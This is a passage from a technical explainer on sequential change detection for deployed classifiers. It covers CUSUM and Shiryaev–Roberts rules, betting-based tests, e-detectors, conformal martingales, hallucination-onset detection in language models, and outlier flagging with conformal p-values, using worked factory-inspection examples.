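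So 446 parts is not a lower limit for every real monitor. The batch rule with a threshold of 12 errors raises a false alarm about once every 23,000 parts, and if the lamp changes at the start of a batch, it detects the change after about 340 parts on average. By the closer approximation, a CUSUM with the same run length would take about 240 parts.

The first-order formula is very inaccurate at short run lengths. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) gives the exact minimum of Pollak's delay for streams of errors when γ is at most one divided by the old error rate. With an old rate of 5%, this covers γ up to 20. At γ = 20, the best rule is to raise an alarm at the first error, which takes 10 parts on average once the error rate has risen to 10%, whereas the first-order formula gives 145.

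Setting the threshold at ln γ is safe but overcautious. At b = 9.2, the example CUSUM would raise a false alarm only about once in 700,000 parts and take about 410 parts to detect the rise to 10%. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, give bounds that hold without any approximation. In the example, these bounds guarantee an average run length of at least 10,000 parts and a worst-case delay of at most 559 parts, which is a first-order term of 446 plus a correction of 113.

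Operators can find a less cautious threshold by simulation, but it may not give exactly the run length they want. With streams of errors, the sum can take only certain values, so the run length changes in jumps as the threshold rises. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) therefore uses the threshold with the smallest run length above 500 for each pair of error rates.

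The choice of f₀ is easier to get wrong. In the example, the average run length of 10,000 applies only while the error rate is 5%. The operator accepts rates up to 7%, and at a steady 7% a CUSUM with this threshold would raise an alarm about once every 850 parts. All of those alarms would be false if the monitor is meant to detect error rates above 7%. Setting the pre-shift rate at 7% corrects this, but D then falls to 0.0062, and the predicted delay for a rise to 10% grows from about 200 parts to about 500 (or from 446 to 1,500 by the first-order formula). Much of the delay in a monitor for harmful shifts comes from this gap between the usual error rate and the highest acceptable one.

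### The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure

CUSUM's optimality applies to Lorden's measure. Its main rival, the *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure*, does better on some others. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points, where CUSUM keeps only the largest:

R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) · f₁(X_n)/f₀(X_n)

Like CUSUM, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure raises an alarm when its statistic reaches a threshold. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that CUSUM has a shorter average delay than Shiryaev–Roberts if the shift comes soon after monitoring starts, but a longer one if the shift comes late.

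Halme and Koivunen found the same pattern when they simulated a shift of half a standard deviation in normally distributed data, with every procedure set to an average run length of 1,000. Both procedures were slowest when the shift came at the very start, because their statistics were then furthest from the alarm threshold. CUSUM had the shorter delay in that worst case. For both procedures, the worst-case delay rose linearly with the logarithm of the run length, with a slope of 1/D, as the theory predicts. D is 0.125 for this shift, so each tenfold increase in the run length adds about 18 observations to the delay.

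For Pollak's measure, the problem had no general solution at finite γ until 2026, when Tajer characterised the exact minimum and gave an algorithm for rules that come as close to it as desired. These rules resemble Shiryaev–Roberts, but the constant 1 in the formula and the threshold may both change over time. In one example where the error rate rises from 25% to 50%, the optimal delay at γ = 2 is 1.5 observations, compared with 2 for the best procedure of the ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts type. In numerical tests on normally distributed data with γ = 10, the advantage over the best such procedure never exceeded about 2%, so an operator loses little by using the older methods.

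### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

A CUSUM with a fixed threshold will eventually raise a false alarm. On the inspection line, 14 errors in a row take the sum from zero past 9.2. Such a run is extremely unlikely at any given moment, but its probability never falls to zero, so an endless stream will eventually contain one. Most false alarms come sooner, from looser clusters of errors. With an average run length of 10,000 parts, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63% within 10,000 parts and over 99% within 50,000.

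A fixed threshold can still limit the chance of any false alarm, δ, if the operator knows how long the monitor will run. The software manual *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) gives an example from a hospital with about one operation a day. The example uses a CUSUM to detect a doubling of the odds that a patient dies within 30 days, with the threshold set by simulation so that the chance of a false alarm over one year is 5%. That limit applies only to the one-year period. If the hospital kept the same threshold for ten years and false alarms came at a steady rate, the chance would grow to about 40%.

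If nobody knows how long the monitor will run, the threshold has to rise. Huang and Veeravalli use

b(n) = ln(ζ(r) · n^r / δ)

at observation n, where r is any number above 1 and ζ(r) is the sum 1 + 1/2^r + 1/3^r + …, which is finite. This works because, when nothing has changed, the chance that the CUSUM statistic is at or above b at any one observation is at most e^(−b). Observation n therefore contributes at most δ/(ζ(r) · n^r) to the total chance of a false alarm. These contributions add up to no more than δ, however long the monitor runs.

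With r = 2, the shares are (6/π²)·δ/n², the same as those Podkopaev and Ramdas tried for repeated tests. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 3.5 at the first part, 12.7 at the hundredth, 21.9 at the 10,000th and 31.1 at the millionth. The first-order delay for a rise to 10% at the 10,000th part is then about 1,060 parts. If the operator knew that the monitor would stop after 10,000 parts, a fixed threshold of 12.2 would give the same 5% limit with a first-order delay of about 590 parts. If the stopping time is unknown, choosing r = 1.1 shortens the delay to about 750 parts, because it lowers the threshold at the 10,000th part to 15.5.

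As with the capped monitors that Saha and Ramdas studied, the worst-case average delay is infinite, but the latency over a period of m observations is finite. Huang and Veeravalli prove that, for large m, any monitor with at most a chance δ of a false alarm in that period has a latency of at least about

[ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1 − δ − δ_D)] / K

where K = ln E₁[f₁/f₀]. For a rise from 5% to 10%, K is 0.0513. With m = 10,000 and both δ and δ_D at 5%, the lower bound is about 236 parts. It looks better than the 446 of Lorden's formula partly because K is always larger than D, which makes this bound weaker. The two also limit different things, so the lower figure doesn't mean that latency is easier to keep short.

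Huang and Veeravalli also prove an upper bound on the latency of their own monitor. In this example, with r = 2, the upper bound is about 2,300 parts, nearly ten times the lower bound. They call the monitor order-optimal because both bounds grow with the logarithm of m. This is useful for long periods, since doubling the period adds only a fixed number of parts to each bound, but the best achievable latency on this line is still uncertain by a factor of nearly ten.

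### Detecting the start of a hallucination

Researchers now apply this theory to language models. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that tests before release are not enough and that operators should monitor deployed models with change-point detection. It adds that the usual assumption of independent observations may not hold for conversations, where each message depends on earlier ones.

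Itkin (2026, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*) compared the theoretical limit with the delays of working detectors. A hallucination here is a stretch of generated text that human annotators marked as unfaithful, and the shift occurs at its first token (a word or part of a word). The detectors used 33 measurements per token, such as the probability the model assigned to that token. Itkin tested them on 2,700 generated texts, of which 943 contained a hallucination.

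Itkin estimated D at 3.5 nats per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens on average, the lower limit on delay is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens, but the detectors were much slower.

| Detector, at one false alarm per 100 tokens | Average delay when it caught the hallucination | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
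| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network feeding a CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| Theoretical limit | 1.3 tokens | – |

The delays in the middle column exclude hallucinations the detector missed. The fastest detector also caught the fewest, so part of its speed may come from catching only the obvious cases. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the averages rose to 56–66 tokens.

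Itkin attributes most of the gap to the network's score, which is the input to the CUSUM. A CUSUM can run on any score that tends to fall before a shift and rise after it, but only the true log-likelihood ratio gives the full D nats per observation. The network's score gave 0.78 nats, which raises the predicted delay from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arises because the theory does not account for the strong correlation between neighbouring tokens' scores or for the shortness of the texts.

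Detectors missed many hallucinations simply because they were short. Lorden's limit assumes that a shift lasts until the monitor finds it, but a hallucination in these texts lasted only about 11 tokens on average, so it had often ended before a detector that needs 11 tokens could find it. The allowance for false alarms was also generous. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, and if false alarms came independently, about 70% of faithful texts of that length would trigger at least one. Itkin notes that limiting this to 1% of texts would require about one false alarm per 10,000 tokens. The theoretical limit would then only double, to 2.6 tokens, but real detectors would miss more hallucinations.

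Itkin added a measurement of how much the model contradicted itself when it regenerated the text, which raised the estimated D by 0.83 nats. The retrained detector was no faster, despite the shorter delay the formula suggests, because its score did not capture the extra evidence.

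## Sequential tests for an unknown shift

To set up a CUSUM, an operator has to guess the error rate after a shift. A failing lamp might raise it to 8% or 40%, and nobody knows which in advance. A *sequential test*, which an operator may check after every observation, can cap the chance of a false alarm without such a guess. Most of the tests below assume only that each loss lies between 0 and 1.

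### Two bounds and a permitted increase

Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the risk after deployment exceeds the risk before deployment by more than a permitted increase, Δ. On the inspection line, Δ could be 2 percentage points, which raises the tolerated risk ε from the old 5% to 7%. Both risks are estimates, which makes the comparison difficult. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Before deployment, use labelled test data to compute an upper bound U on the original risk. This bound may be too low with probability at most δ/2.
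2. After each new label, compute a lower bound L on the risk since deployment. The chance that L is ever too high, at any time, may be at most δ/2.
3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U + Δ.

If the true increase is no more than Δ, an alarm can occur only when U is too low or L is too high. The chance of any false alarm is therefore at most δ/2 + δ/2 = δ, however long the monitor runs.

A loose U can keep the test from detecting a harmful shift. Suppose the factory measured the 5% error rate on 1,000 photographs and sets δ at 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores how much the losses vary, adds 3.9 points to the measured rate. The alarm limit becomes 10.9%, so a lamp change that raises the error rate to 10% has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering an alarm. An exact bound for error counts adds only about 1.3 points, which gives a limit of 8.3%. An operator with an absolute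 limit, such as "never above 7%", can skip the first step and compare L with that limit.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the procedure on two sets of deliberately damaged images. One was MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits on which only moving the digits sideways did consistent harm. They set Δ at 10 points, fed the network batches of 50 images and repeated each condition 50 times. When they retrained the network, the result for moved digits held for all five versions.

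The other experiment used CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with three strengths of fog added. The classifier returned a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the loss was 1 if the true label was missing from the set. They tuned the sets to miss the true label at most 10% of the time on clean images and allowed that rate to rise by 5 percentage points. Only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm. When they tuned the classifier to miss at most 5%, it returned larger sets and fog did less harm, but the thickest fog still triggered alarms. A test for any change in the images could justifiably have raised an alarm at every strength of fog.

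### The wealth process

Timans and colleagues test the risk against a fixed ε. They imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each label arrives, that the loss will be above ε. After t losses z₁, …, z_t, the wealth is

M_t = [1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)] × … × [1 + λ_t(z_t − ε)]

The bet λ must be at least 0 and less than 1/ε, which keeps the wealth from going negative. It may depend on earlier losses but not on the current one. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

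With ε at 7% and a fixed bet of 0.5, a correct decision multiplies the wealth by 1 − 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.965, and an error multiplies it by 1 + 0.5 × 0.93 = 1.465. In this example, the classifier gets two of eight parts wrong.

| Part | Decision | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.965 | 0.931 |
| 3 | Error | 1.465 | 1.364 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.965 | 1.316 |
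| 5 | Correct | 0.965 | 1.270 |
| 6 | Correct | 0.965 | 1.226 |
| 7 | Error | 1.465 | 1.796 |
| 8 | Correct | 0.965 | 1.733 |

Two errors in eight parts is a high rate but little evidence, and for δ = 5% the wealth has to reach 20. At a steady error rate of 10%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.0061 per part, so it takes roughly 490 parts to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, if the shift is there from the start.

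Too large a bet delays the alarm. At a bet of 1, the losses on correct decisions almost cancel the gains on errors, so the wealth barely grows and the same alarm takes about 6,800 parts. At bets much above 1, the wealth usually shrinks even after the lamp change. The best fixed bet against a 10% error rate is 0.46. At that bet, the wealth is multiplied by 0.10/0.07 after an error and by 0.90/0.93 after a correct decision. These are the likelihood ratios for a rise from 7% to 10%, so the gambler is running the likelihood-ratio test for that rise. A gambler who doesn't know the new error rate has to guess the best bet or learn it.

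### Why the cap holds

Suppose the risk never exceeds ε, whatever has happened so far. Given the past, the average of the next factor is

1 + λ(E[z | past] − ε) ≤ 1

so the wealth never grows on average. A process with this property is a *supermartingale*. No rule for stopping that uses only past results can give the gambler an average wealth above the starting value of 1.

Now let the gambler stop as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, or after n parts if it hasn't done so by then. The average wealth at that moment is at most 1. It is also at least 1/δ times the probability that the wealth reached 1/δ, since wealth is never negative. So

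(1/δ) × P(wealth reaches 1/δ within n parts) ≤ 1

and the probability is at most δ. Nothing in this argument depends on n, so the cap also holds for a monitor that runs for ever. This is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The losses don't have to be independent, and the risk may move about as long as it stays at or below ε.

The betting-based lower bound, one choice for L, comes from the same calculation. It is the lowest error rate against which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached its limit. Uncertainty about the original risk slows detection. It raises the risk limit from 7% to 8.3%, and even the best fixed bet then needs about 1,700 parts to detect a rise to 10%. This form of L also assumes a constant risk. For data that drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, on the average risk since deployment.

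The cap covers one monitored classifier. Timans and colleagues monitor many versions of a classifier in parallel, each with its own cut-off for flagging an input and its own cap. They warn that an operator who keeps switching to whichever version still looks safe has no guarantee without a further correction.

### The cost of a long good period

While the classifier works well, the gambler loses money. Timans and colleagues analyse what this does to the delay when the risk stays within ε until observation T and then rises to ε + μ. For a fixed bet, their proof gives an expected delay of about

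ln(1/δ)/(λμ) + (total shortfall before the shift)/μ

where the shortfall at each step is ε minus the risk at that step. In the worst case the classifier makes no mistakes before the shift, so the total shortfall is Tε and the extra delay is Tε/μ. If the lamp fails after 10,000 perfect parts, with ε = 7% and μ = 3%, the extra delay is about 23,300 parts. The bet λ cancels out of this term, although the bound as they state it, of order (ln(1/δ) + T)/(λμ), leaves the λ in.

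On the actual line the old error rate was 5%, so the shortfall is 2 points per part and the formula gives an extra 6,700 parts. This is too low for a bet of 0.5, because the proof replaces ln(1 + x) with x, which is accurate only for small bets. Without this approximation, the extra delay is about 24,100 parts. A smaller bet loses less in the good period but also gains less afterwards. The best bet for this example, about 0.07, still takes about 9,600 parts in all.

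Timans and colleagues therefore let the bet adapt. If m and s² are the mean and variance of the losses so far, the bet is

λ = (m − ε) / (s² + (m − ε)²)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1/(2ε). While the average loss is at or below ε, the gambler bets nothing and loses nothing. But the average has a long memory. After 10,000 good parts it takes another 6,667 bad ones to pass 7%, and the first bets after that are tiny, so the alarm comes after roughly 9,700 parts. On this line the adaptive bet does no better than the best fixed one, though the operator no longer has to know the size and date of the shift to choose it.

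If the gambler uses a sliding window and calculates m and s² from only the last 500 parts, the average passes 7% about 200 parts after the lamp change. Very short windows lead to losing bets when nothing has changed. At the old error rate of 5%, about 24% of windows of 50 parts contain four or more errors, and after each of these the gambler places a bet that loses on average. These losses add up over a long good period.

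Timans and colleagues warn that windows make false alarms more likely, but a window used only to set the bet leaves the 5% cap intact, because the bet still depends only on past losses and the wealth still includes every bet. The cap no longer holds if the operator calculates the wealth from only the last 50 factors, since this removes losses from earlier bets. With a fixed bet of 0.5, any 50 consecutive parts with 12 errors would then trigger an alarm, and an endless stream will eventually contain such a stretch by chance. In the experiments by Timans and colleagues, the wealth process raised no false alarms at any window length, but those streams were finite.

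### Average risk or current risk

The same alarm can be false when judged by the running average of Podkopaev and Ramdas but correct when judged by the current risk of Timans and colleagues. Suppose the lamp flickers for 500 parts after 10,000 good ones, raising the error rate to 10%. The average since deployment barely moves from 5%, so by that measure nothing harmful has happened and an alarm would be false. But the current risk was above ε for those 500 parts, which would make the alarm correct.

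Or suppose the line has an error rate of 4% by day and 9% by night. The average never passes 7%, yet every night the line ships more defective parts than the operator accepts. If a bad night does the same harm whatever the average, it is better to monitor the current risk. The average suits an operator who is responsible for a total, such as the number of wrong decisions in a year. After a long bad period, though, the average can stay above the limit well after someone has replaced the lamp.

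A monitor that defines harm by the current risk can still miss violations. A wealth process with a fixed bet of 0.5 would probably miss the bad nights, because its gains at night are smaller than its losses by day. Timans and colleagues prove eventual detection only for a risk that eventually stays above ε. An alarm shows only that the risk has exceeded ε at some time since monitoring began, so the lamp may have recovered before the alarm.

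### Restarts and e-detectors

To avoid the long memory, the monitor can start a new gambler at every part, each with a wealth of 1, and raise an alarm when any gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ. The gambler who starts just after the lamp change has no losses to recover. However, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is then no longer capped at δ. Lorden's theorem instead guarantees an average run length, the expected number of parts before a false alarm, of at least 1/δ.

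Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a short proof. Let N be the number of the part at which the alarm sounds when nothing is wrong. By then N gamblers have started, and each has an average wealth of at most 1, so their total wealth at the alarm averages at most E[N]. The total must be at least 1/δ for an alarm. Hence

E[N] ≥ 1/δ

With δ = 0.1, the guarantee is an average of at least 10 parts before a false alarm. The actual average can be close to this minimum. If the operator raises an alarm when the gamblers' total wealth reaches 10, and all of them bet 0.5, the alarm sounds by the 13th part even if the classifier makes no mistakes. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 parts, the operator has to set the threshold to 10,000.

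An *e-detector* is any non-negative running score whose average at an alarm is no more than the average number of observations up to that alarm, as long as nothing has changed. The total wealth of the gamblers is one example and the largest single wealth is another. The operator doesn't have to keep thousands of accounts. If F is the latest factor, 1 + λ(z − ε), the two scores update as

total: S_n = F × (S_{n−1} + 1)

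largest: C_n = F × max(C_{n−1}, 1)

These are the Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM formulas with the betting factor in place of the likelihood ratio. Shin and colleagues recommend the total when both scores use the same threshold, because it always reaches the threshold no later than the other score and has the same guarantee.

They also describe a way to keep the lifetime cap. Each gambler starts with a share of wealth instead of a full unit, and the shares of all gamblers, present and future, add up to at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies to the total wealth. Gamblers who start late have little wealth, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time at which the shift begins. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) keeps this growth small by using shares that shrink only slightly faster than 1/k for the k-th gambler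 to start.

The table compares these options when a lamp fails after 10,000 parts, raising the error rate from 5% to 10%, with ε = 7%. The delays are first-order estimates that ignore chance variation.

| Test | Promise about false alarms | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| One gambler, fixed bet of 0.5 | At most a 5% chance of any | 24,600 parts |
| One gambler, fixed bet of 0.07 | At most a 5% chance of any | 9,600 parts |
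| One gambler, adaptive bet, full history | At most a 5% chance of any | 9,700 parts |
| A new gambler at each part, shrinking shares, bet of 0.5 | At most a 5% chance of any | 2,700 parts |
| A new gambler at each part, full shares, bet of 0.5 | Average run length of at least 10,000 parts | 1,500 parts |

Most of the delay under a lifetime cap comes from using one gambler for the whole history, and restarts remove that delay while keeping the cap. If the operator can accept a false alarm about every 10,000 parts, the method in the last row shortens the delay further. A CUSUM with a simulated threshold detects the shift after only about 500 parts at the same average run length, but the simulation requires independent errors at a known rate. Shin and colleagues regard 1/δ as the only reasonable threshold when the data before the shift may vary in unknown ways.

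A bet of 0.5 is a guess at the size of the shift. At a 40% error rate, the e-detector would need about 70 parts to reach 10,000 with this bet and 21 with the ideal one. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an operator can run five different bets and use their average. The average is always at least a fifth of the best one, so the logarithm of its wealth is at most ln 5 lower. For the rise to 10%, making up that difference takes at most about 260 extra parts.

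Shin and colleagues tested the method on the margins by which the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team, won or lost each game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points, and looked for a change from an average margin of −1 or lower to one above +1. With a threshold of 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 games (more than ten regular seasons) before a false alarm, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James rejoined the team.

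### Conformal test martingales

All the tests so far need a tolerated risk. A *conformal test martingale* does not, because it tests whether the data have changed in any way that a chosen score can reveal. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) traces the first attempt to detect changes with such a martingale to a 2005 paper by Ho. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposes using these martingales to decide when a model needs retraining.

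The method gives each observation a score, such as the true value minus the model's prediction. It then ranks the newest score among all scores so far and converts the rank to a number p between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. If the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, these numbers are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against this. One simple bet on high ranks multiplies the wealth by 1 + (p − 0.5), so the wealth grows by 40% when p is 0.9 and shrinks by 40% when p is 0.1. If the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality.

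Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then tested them on 1,000 more white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. With a small neural network and an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay after the switch was 55 wines when the score was the signed error and 88 when it was the size of the error. With support vector regression and the size of the error, the median delay was 720 wines, and at least a quarter of runs ended without an alarm. The guarantee against false alarms holds for any score, but the delay depends heavily on which score the operator picks.

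The martingale also shrinks during a long period without a shift. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, its median wealth after a million unchanged observations was 10^−1720. They switch to CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts versions for long runs, and estimate that a CUSUM with a rising threshold overtakes the single martingale after about 900 observations. Their Shiryaev–Roberts version, set for an average run length of a million, averaged 1.125 million observations before a false alarm in simulation, with a standard deviation almost as large. Half of the false alarms came before observation 781,000, which is a problem if retraining has to be planned in advance.

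Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of a single conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the time before the shift. They also prove that the CUSUM version can be far slower than necessary. Their method restarts the bets at every observation and uses recent ranks to estimate which scores have become more common. For late shifts, its delay approaches (ln T)/D with a lifetime cap, or (ln γ)/D with an average run length of γ, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a simpler simulation with a fixed score, restarts alone cut the median delay by a factor of about 350 for the latest shifts tested.

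Early shifts remain hard to detect under a lifetime cap because, as Saha and Ramdas argued, the new distribution could equally have been the original one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas add that waiting for more data doesn't help. If the lamp fails after ten parts, only those ten parts show what the stream was like before the failure.

### Do conformal tests react to benign shifts?

Podkopaev and Ramdas object that a conformal test detects change whether or not it is harmful. They simulated a classifier for two overlapping classes, trained when the less common class made up 25% of the data, and used a score based on the true labels. The share of that class rose slowly from 10% to 45% in one stream, which was benign by their definition, and from 50% to 85% in another, which was harmful. The martingales behaved similarly in both. They also missed a harmful shift that was present from the start, as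 the theory predicts, and many missed one that came after only 100 ordinary observations. The test ranks each new observation against earlier ones, so when a shift lasts, more and more of the comparison data come from after the shift, and the evidence can fade while the harm continues.

Vovk and colleagues had given a partial answer a year earlier by using scores based on a model's errors. If a change in the inputs does not affect those errors, the score will not trigger an alarm. In their wine experiment, the evidence of a shift grew fastest for the neural network, which lost the most accuracy. A score that ignored the labels and measured only the distance to the nearest training example had the shortest median delay, 29 wines, but it would react the same way even if the model made no errors on red wines.

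The choice of score can therefore make a conformal test less sensitive to harmless changes in the inputs, but it doesn't let the operator specify ε. A rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% changes the ranks and, given enough data, can trigger an alarm. So can a fall from 5% to 3%, if the gambler bets on both high and low ranks as Vovk and colleagues do. Such an alarm is a reasonable prompt to re-examine the model but weak grounds for stopping the line, because the classifier may not have become worse.

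## Outlier flagging and the measured price of fewer false alarms

Sequential tests need many observations before they raise an alarm. An outlier detector is much faster because it judges each input by itself, but it makes many mistakes because a single input provides little evidence.

### A score, a cut-off and two errors

An outlier detector gives each input an *outlier score*, which should be higher for stranger inputs. The score may be the distance to the nearest training example, or a measure of how unsure the classifier is. The detector flags every input whose score reaches a *cut-off*. It can flag a normal input, which is a false alarm, or miss an outlier. A higher cut-off gives fewer false alarms and more misses.

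Suppose 1 photograph in 1,000 on the inspection line shows an outlier, and the detector flags 95% of outliers and 5% of normal photographs. Among 100,000 photographs, it flags 95 of the 100 outliers and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 flags are right, or about 2%. If outliers make up a share π of the inputs, and the detector flags a share c of the outliers and a share f of the normal inputs, then

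share of flags that are right = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

Catching every outlier would barely change the result, because nearly all the flags come from normal photographs. The false alarm rate f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be right.

The example's catch rate is also optimistic. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that on a standard benchmark, cut-offs that flag 5% of normal images miss 60% to 96% of outliers. If 1 image in 1,000 were an outlier, fewer than 1% of such a detector's flags would be correct.

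### One image or a window of images

Testing a window of inputs is slower than flagging single inputs, but it uses more evidence. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* compares the two approaches on aerial photographs. The researchers trained classifiers on one collection of photographs and applied them to another with the same kinds of scene. The smallest classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%.

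Six single-image detectors had trouble telling the two collections apart, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. At a cut-off that classified 95% of one collection correctly, they misclassified 83% to 88% of the other. This isn't surprising, since both collections contain the same kinds of scenes, such as beaches. Tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images did better, but some needed larger windows than others. The Cramér–von Mises test, which compares two cumulative distributions, had a high detection rate even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, had a low detection rate with small windows.

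Pooling helps so much because an average varies less than a single score, as a rough calculation shows. If outlier scores were normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.77 would mean that the new collection scores about one standard deviation higher on average. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detector would then flag 28% of individual new images. The average of 16 scores varies a quarter as much as one score, so a test on that average would detect more than 99% of windows of new images.

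The study leaves out the time needed to fill a window, because that time depends on the application. The single-image detectors took less than 4 milliseconds per image. On a line that photographs a part every ten seconds, a window of 16 takes almost three minutes to fill and a window of 64 almost eleven. The study's detection rates also apply only to windows containing only new images and do not measure false alarms on old ones.

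If only a few inputs are unusual, the normal ones in the window dilute them. Leong (2026) simulated this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* for a safety classifier, which judges whether messages to a chatbot are harmful. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the last 100 scores detected 80% of shifts only when at least 20% of messages were unusual. A CUSUM, which isn't limited to a window, reached that rate when 4% were unusual, but took about 930 messages. When 12% were unusual, the CUSUM took 88 messages on average, while the window test took 1,421 and caught only 55% of the shifts. The simulation started every detector at the moment of the shift and drew the scores from an idealised distribution, so real delays may differ.

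### Conformal p-values

An operator who has no examples of outliers can still choose a cut-off with a known false-alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, do this with n normal inputs that nobody used to train the detector, called the calibration set. The *conformal p-value* of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs with an equal or higher score) / (n + 1)

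If 4 of 999 calibration photographs score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A normal input is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration inputs, so flagging every input with p ≤ 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. This limit holds for any score, but a poor score makes the detector miss more outliers.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration photographs. This limit holds only on average over all the calibration sets the factory might have collected, but the factory uses one set for every part. Bates and colleagues cite a result showing that the actual rate for a given set follows a beta distribution. With 999 photographs and a target of 0.1%, about one calibration set in seven gives a rate above 0.2%, twice the target.

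Bates and colleagues correct for this by increasing the p-values until the limit holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. Under this version of the correction, an operator who wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs about 4,600 calibration photographs before the detector can flag anything.

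The shared calibration set also causes a problem when an operator combines the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent. But p-values from one calibration set depend on each other, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. An unlucky set can make them all too small at once. The correlation between the p-values of any two normal inputs is only about 1/n, but its effect adds up over a large batch. Bates and colleagues prove that if the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, Fisher's method at a nominal 5% level raises false alarms 20.5% of the time. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 72%. They also derive a corrected version of the test.

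### Limiting the share of false flags

Someone has to check each flag, so an operator may care most about what fraction of flags are false. The *false discovery proportion* is the number of false flags divided by the total number of flags, or zero if there are no flags. In the example with 1 outlier in 1,000, it is about 98%. The average of this proportion over repeated use is the *false discovery rate*.

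The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate below a chosen level q for a batch of m inputs. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rq/m. It then flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure works with conformal p-values despite their dependence.

Rare outliers are still hard to flag. If a batch of 1,000 photographs contains one outlier and q is 10%, the procedure can flag that photograph by itself only if its p-value is at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration photographs. If the batch contains ten clear outliers, 999 calibration photographs are enough.

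Many flags can be false in the long run even when the false discovery rate is low. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that most methods control only the average proportion of flags that are false. Suppose the factory applies the procedure to batches of 100 photographs, with q at 10%. Out of 1,000 batches, about 905 contain no outlier, and the procedure raises at least one false flag in about 90 of those. Even if it catches all 100 outliers in the other batches, almost half of its flags are false. The average proportion stays below 10% because most batches have no flags and count as zero.

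The procedure also has to wait for the whole batch. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) argues that this delay is undesirable in a stream, and that capping the chance of any false flag is also a poor choice because it leaves very few detections on a long stream. The usual alternative is *alpha-investing*, which starts with a small budget of permitted error. Each test uses some of the budget and each flag adds to it, so the detector can decide about each input as it arrives. After a long stretch without flags, the budget runs low and only more extreme outliers are flagged. *e-GAI* (2025) develops a version based on e-values, a class of evidence measures that includes the wealth process. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) extends online testing to cases where the detector later receives feedback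 on whether its decisions were right.

### Learning the cut-off from human labels

Conformal p-values limit false alarms but not misses. In medical diagnosis, accepting a scan of an unfamiliar disease as normal may be the worse error, and Vishwakarma and colleagues cap the share of outliers that a detector misses. (They call a missed outlier a "false positive", because they treat normal inputs as the positive class.)

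The system first sends every input to a human expert. As confirmed outliers accumulate, it estimates the share that each possible cut-off would have missed and adds a safety margin. It then uses the highest cut-off for which the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%. The expert labels all flagged inputs and a random 20% of the others. Each outlier found in this random sample counts five times in the estimate, to make up for those that nobody checked.

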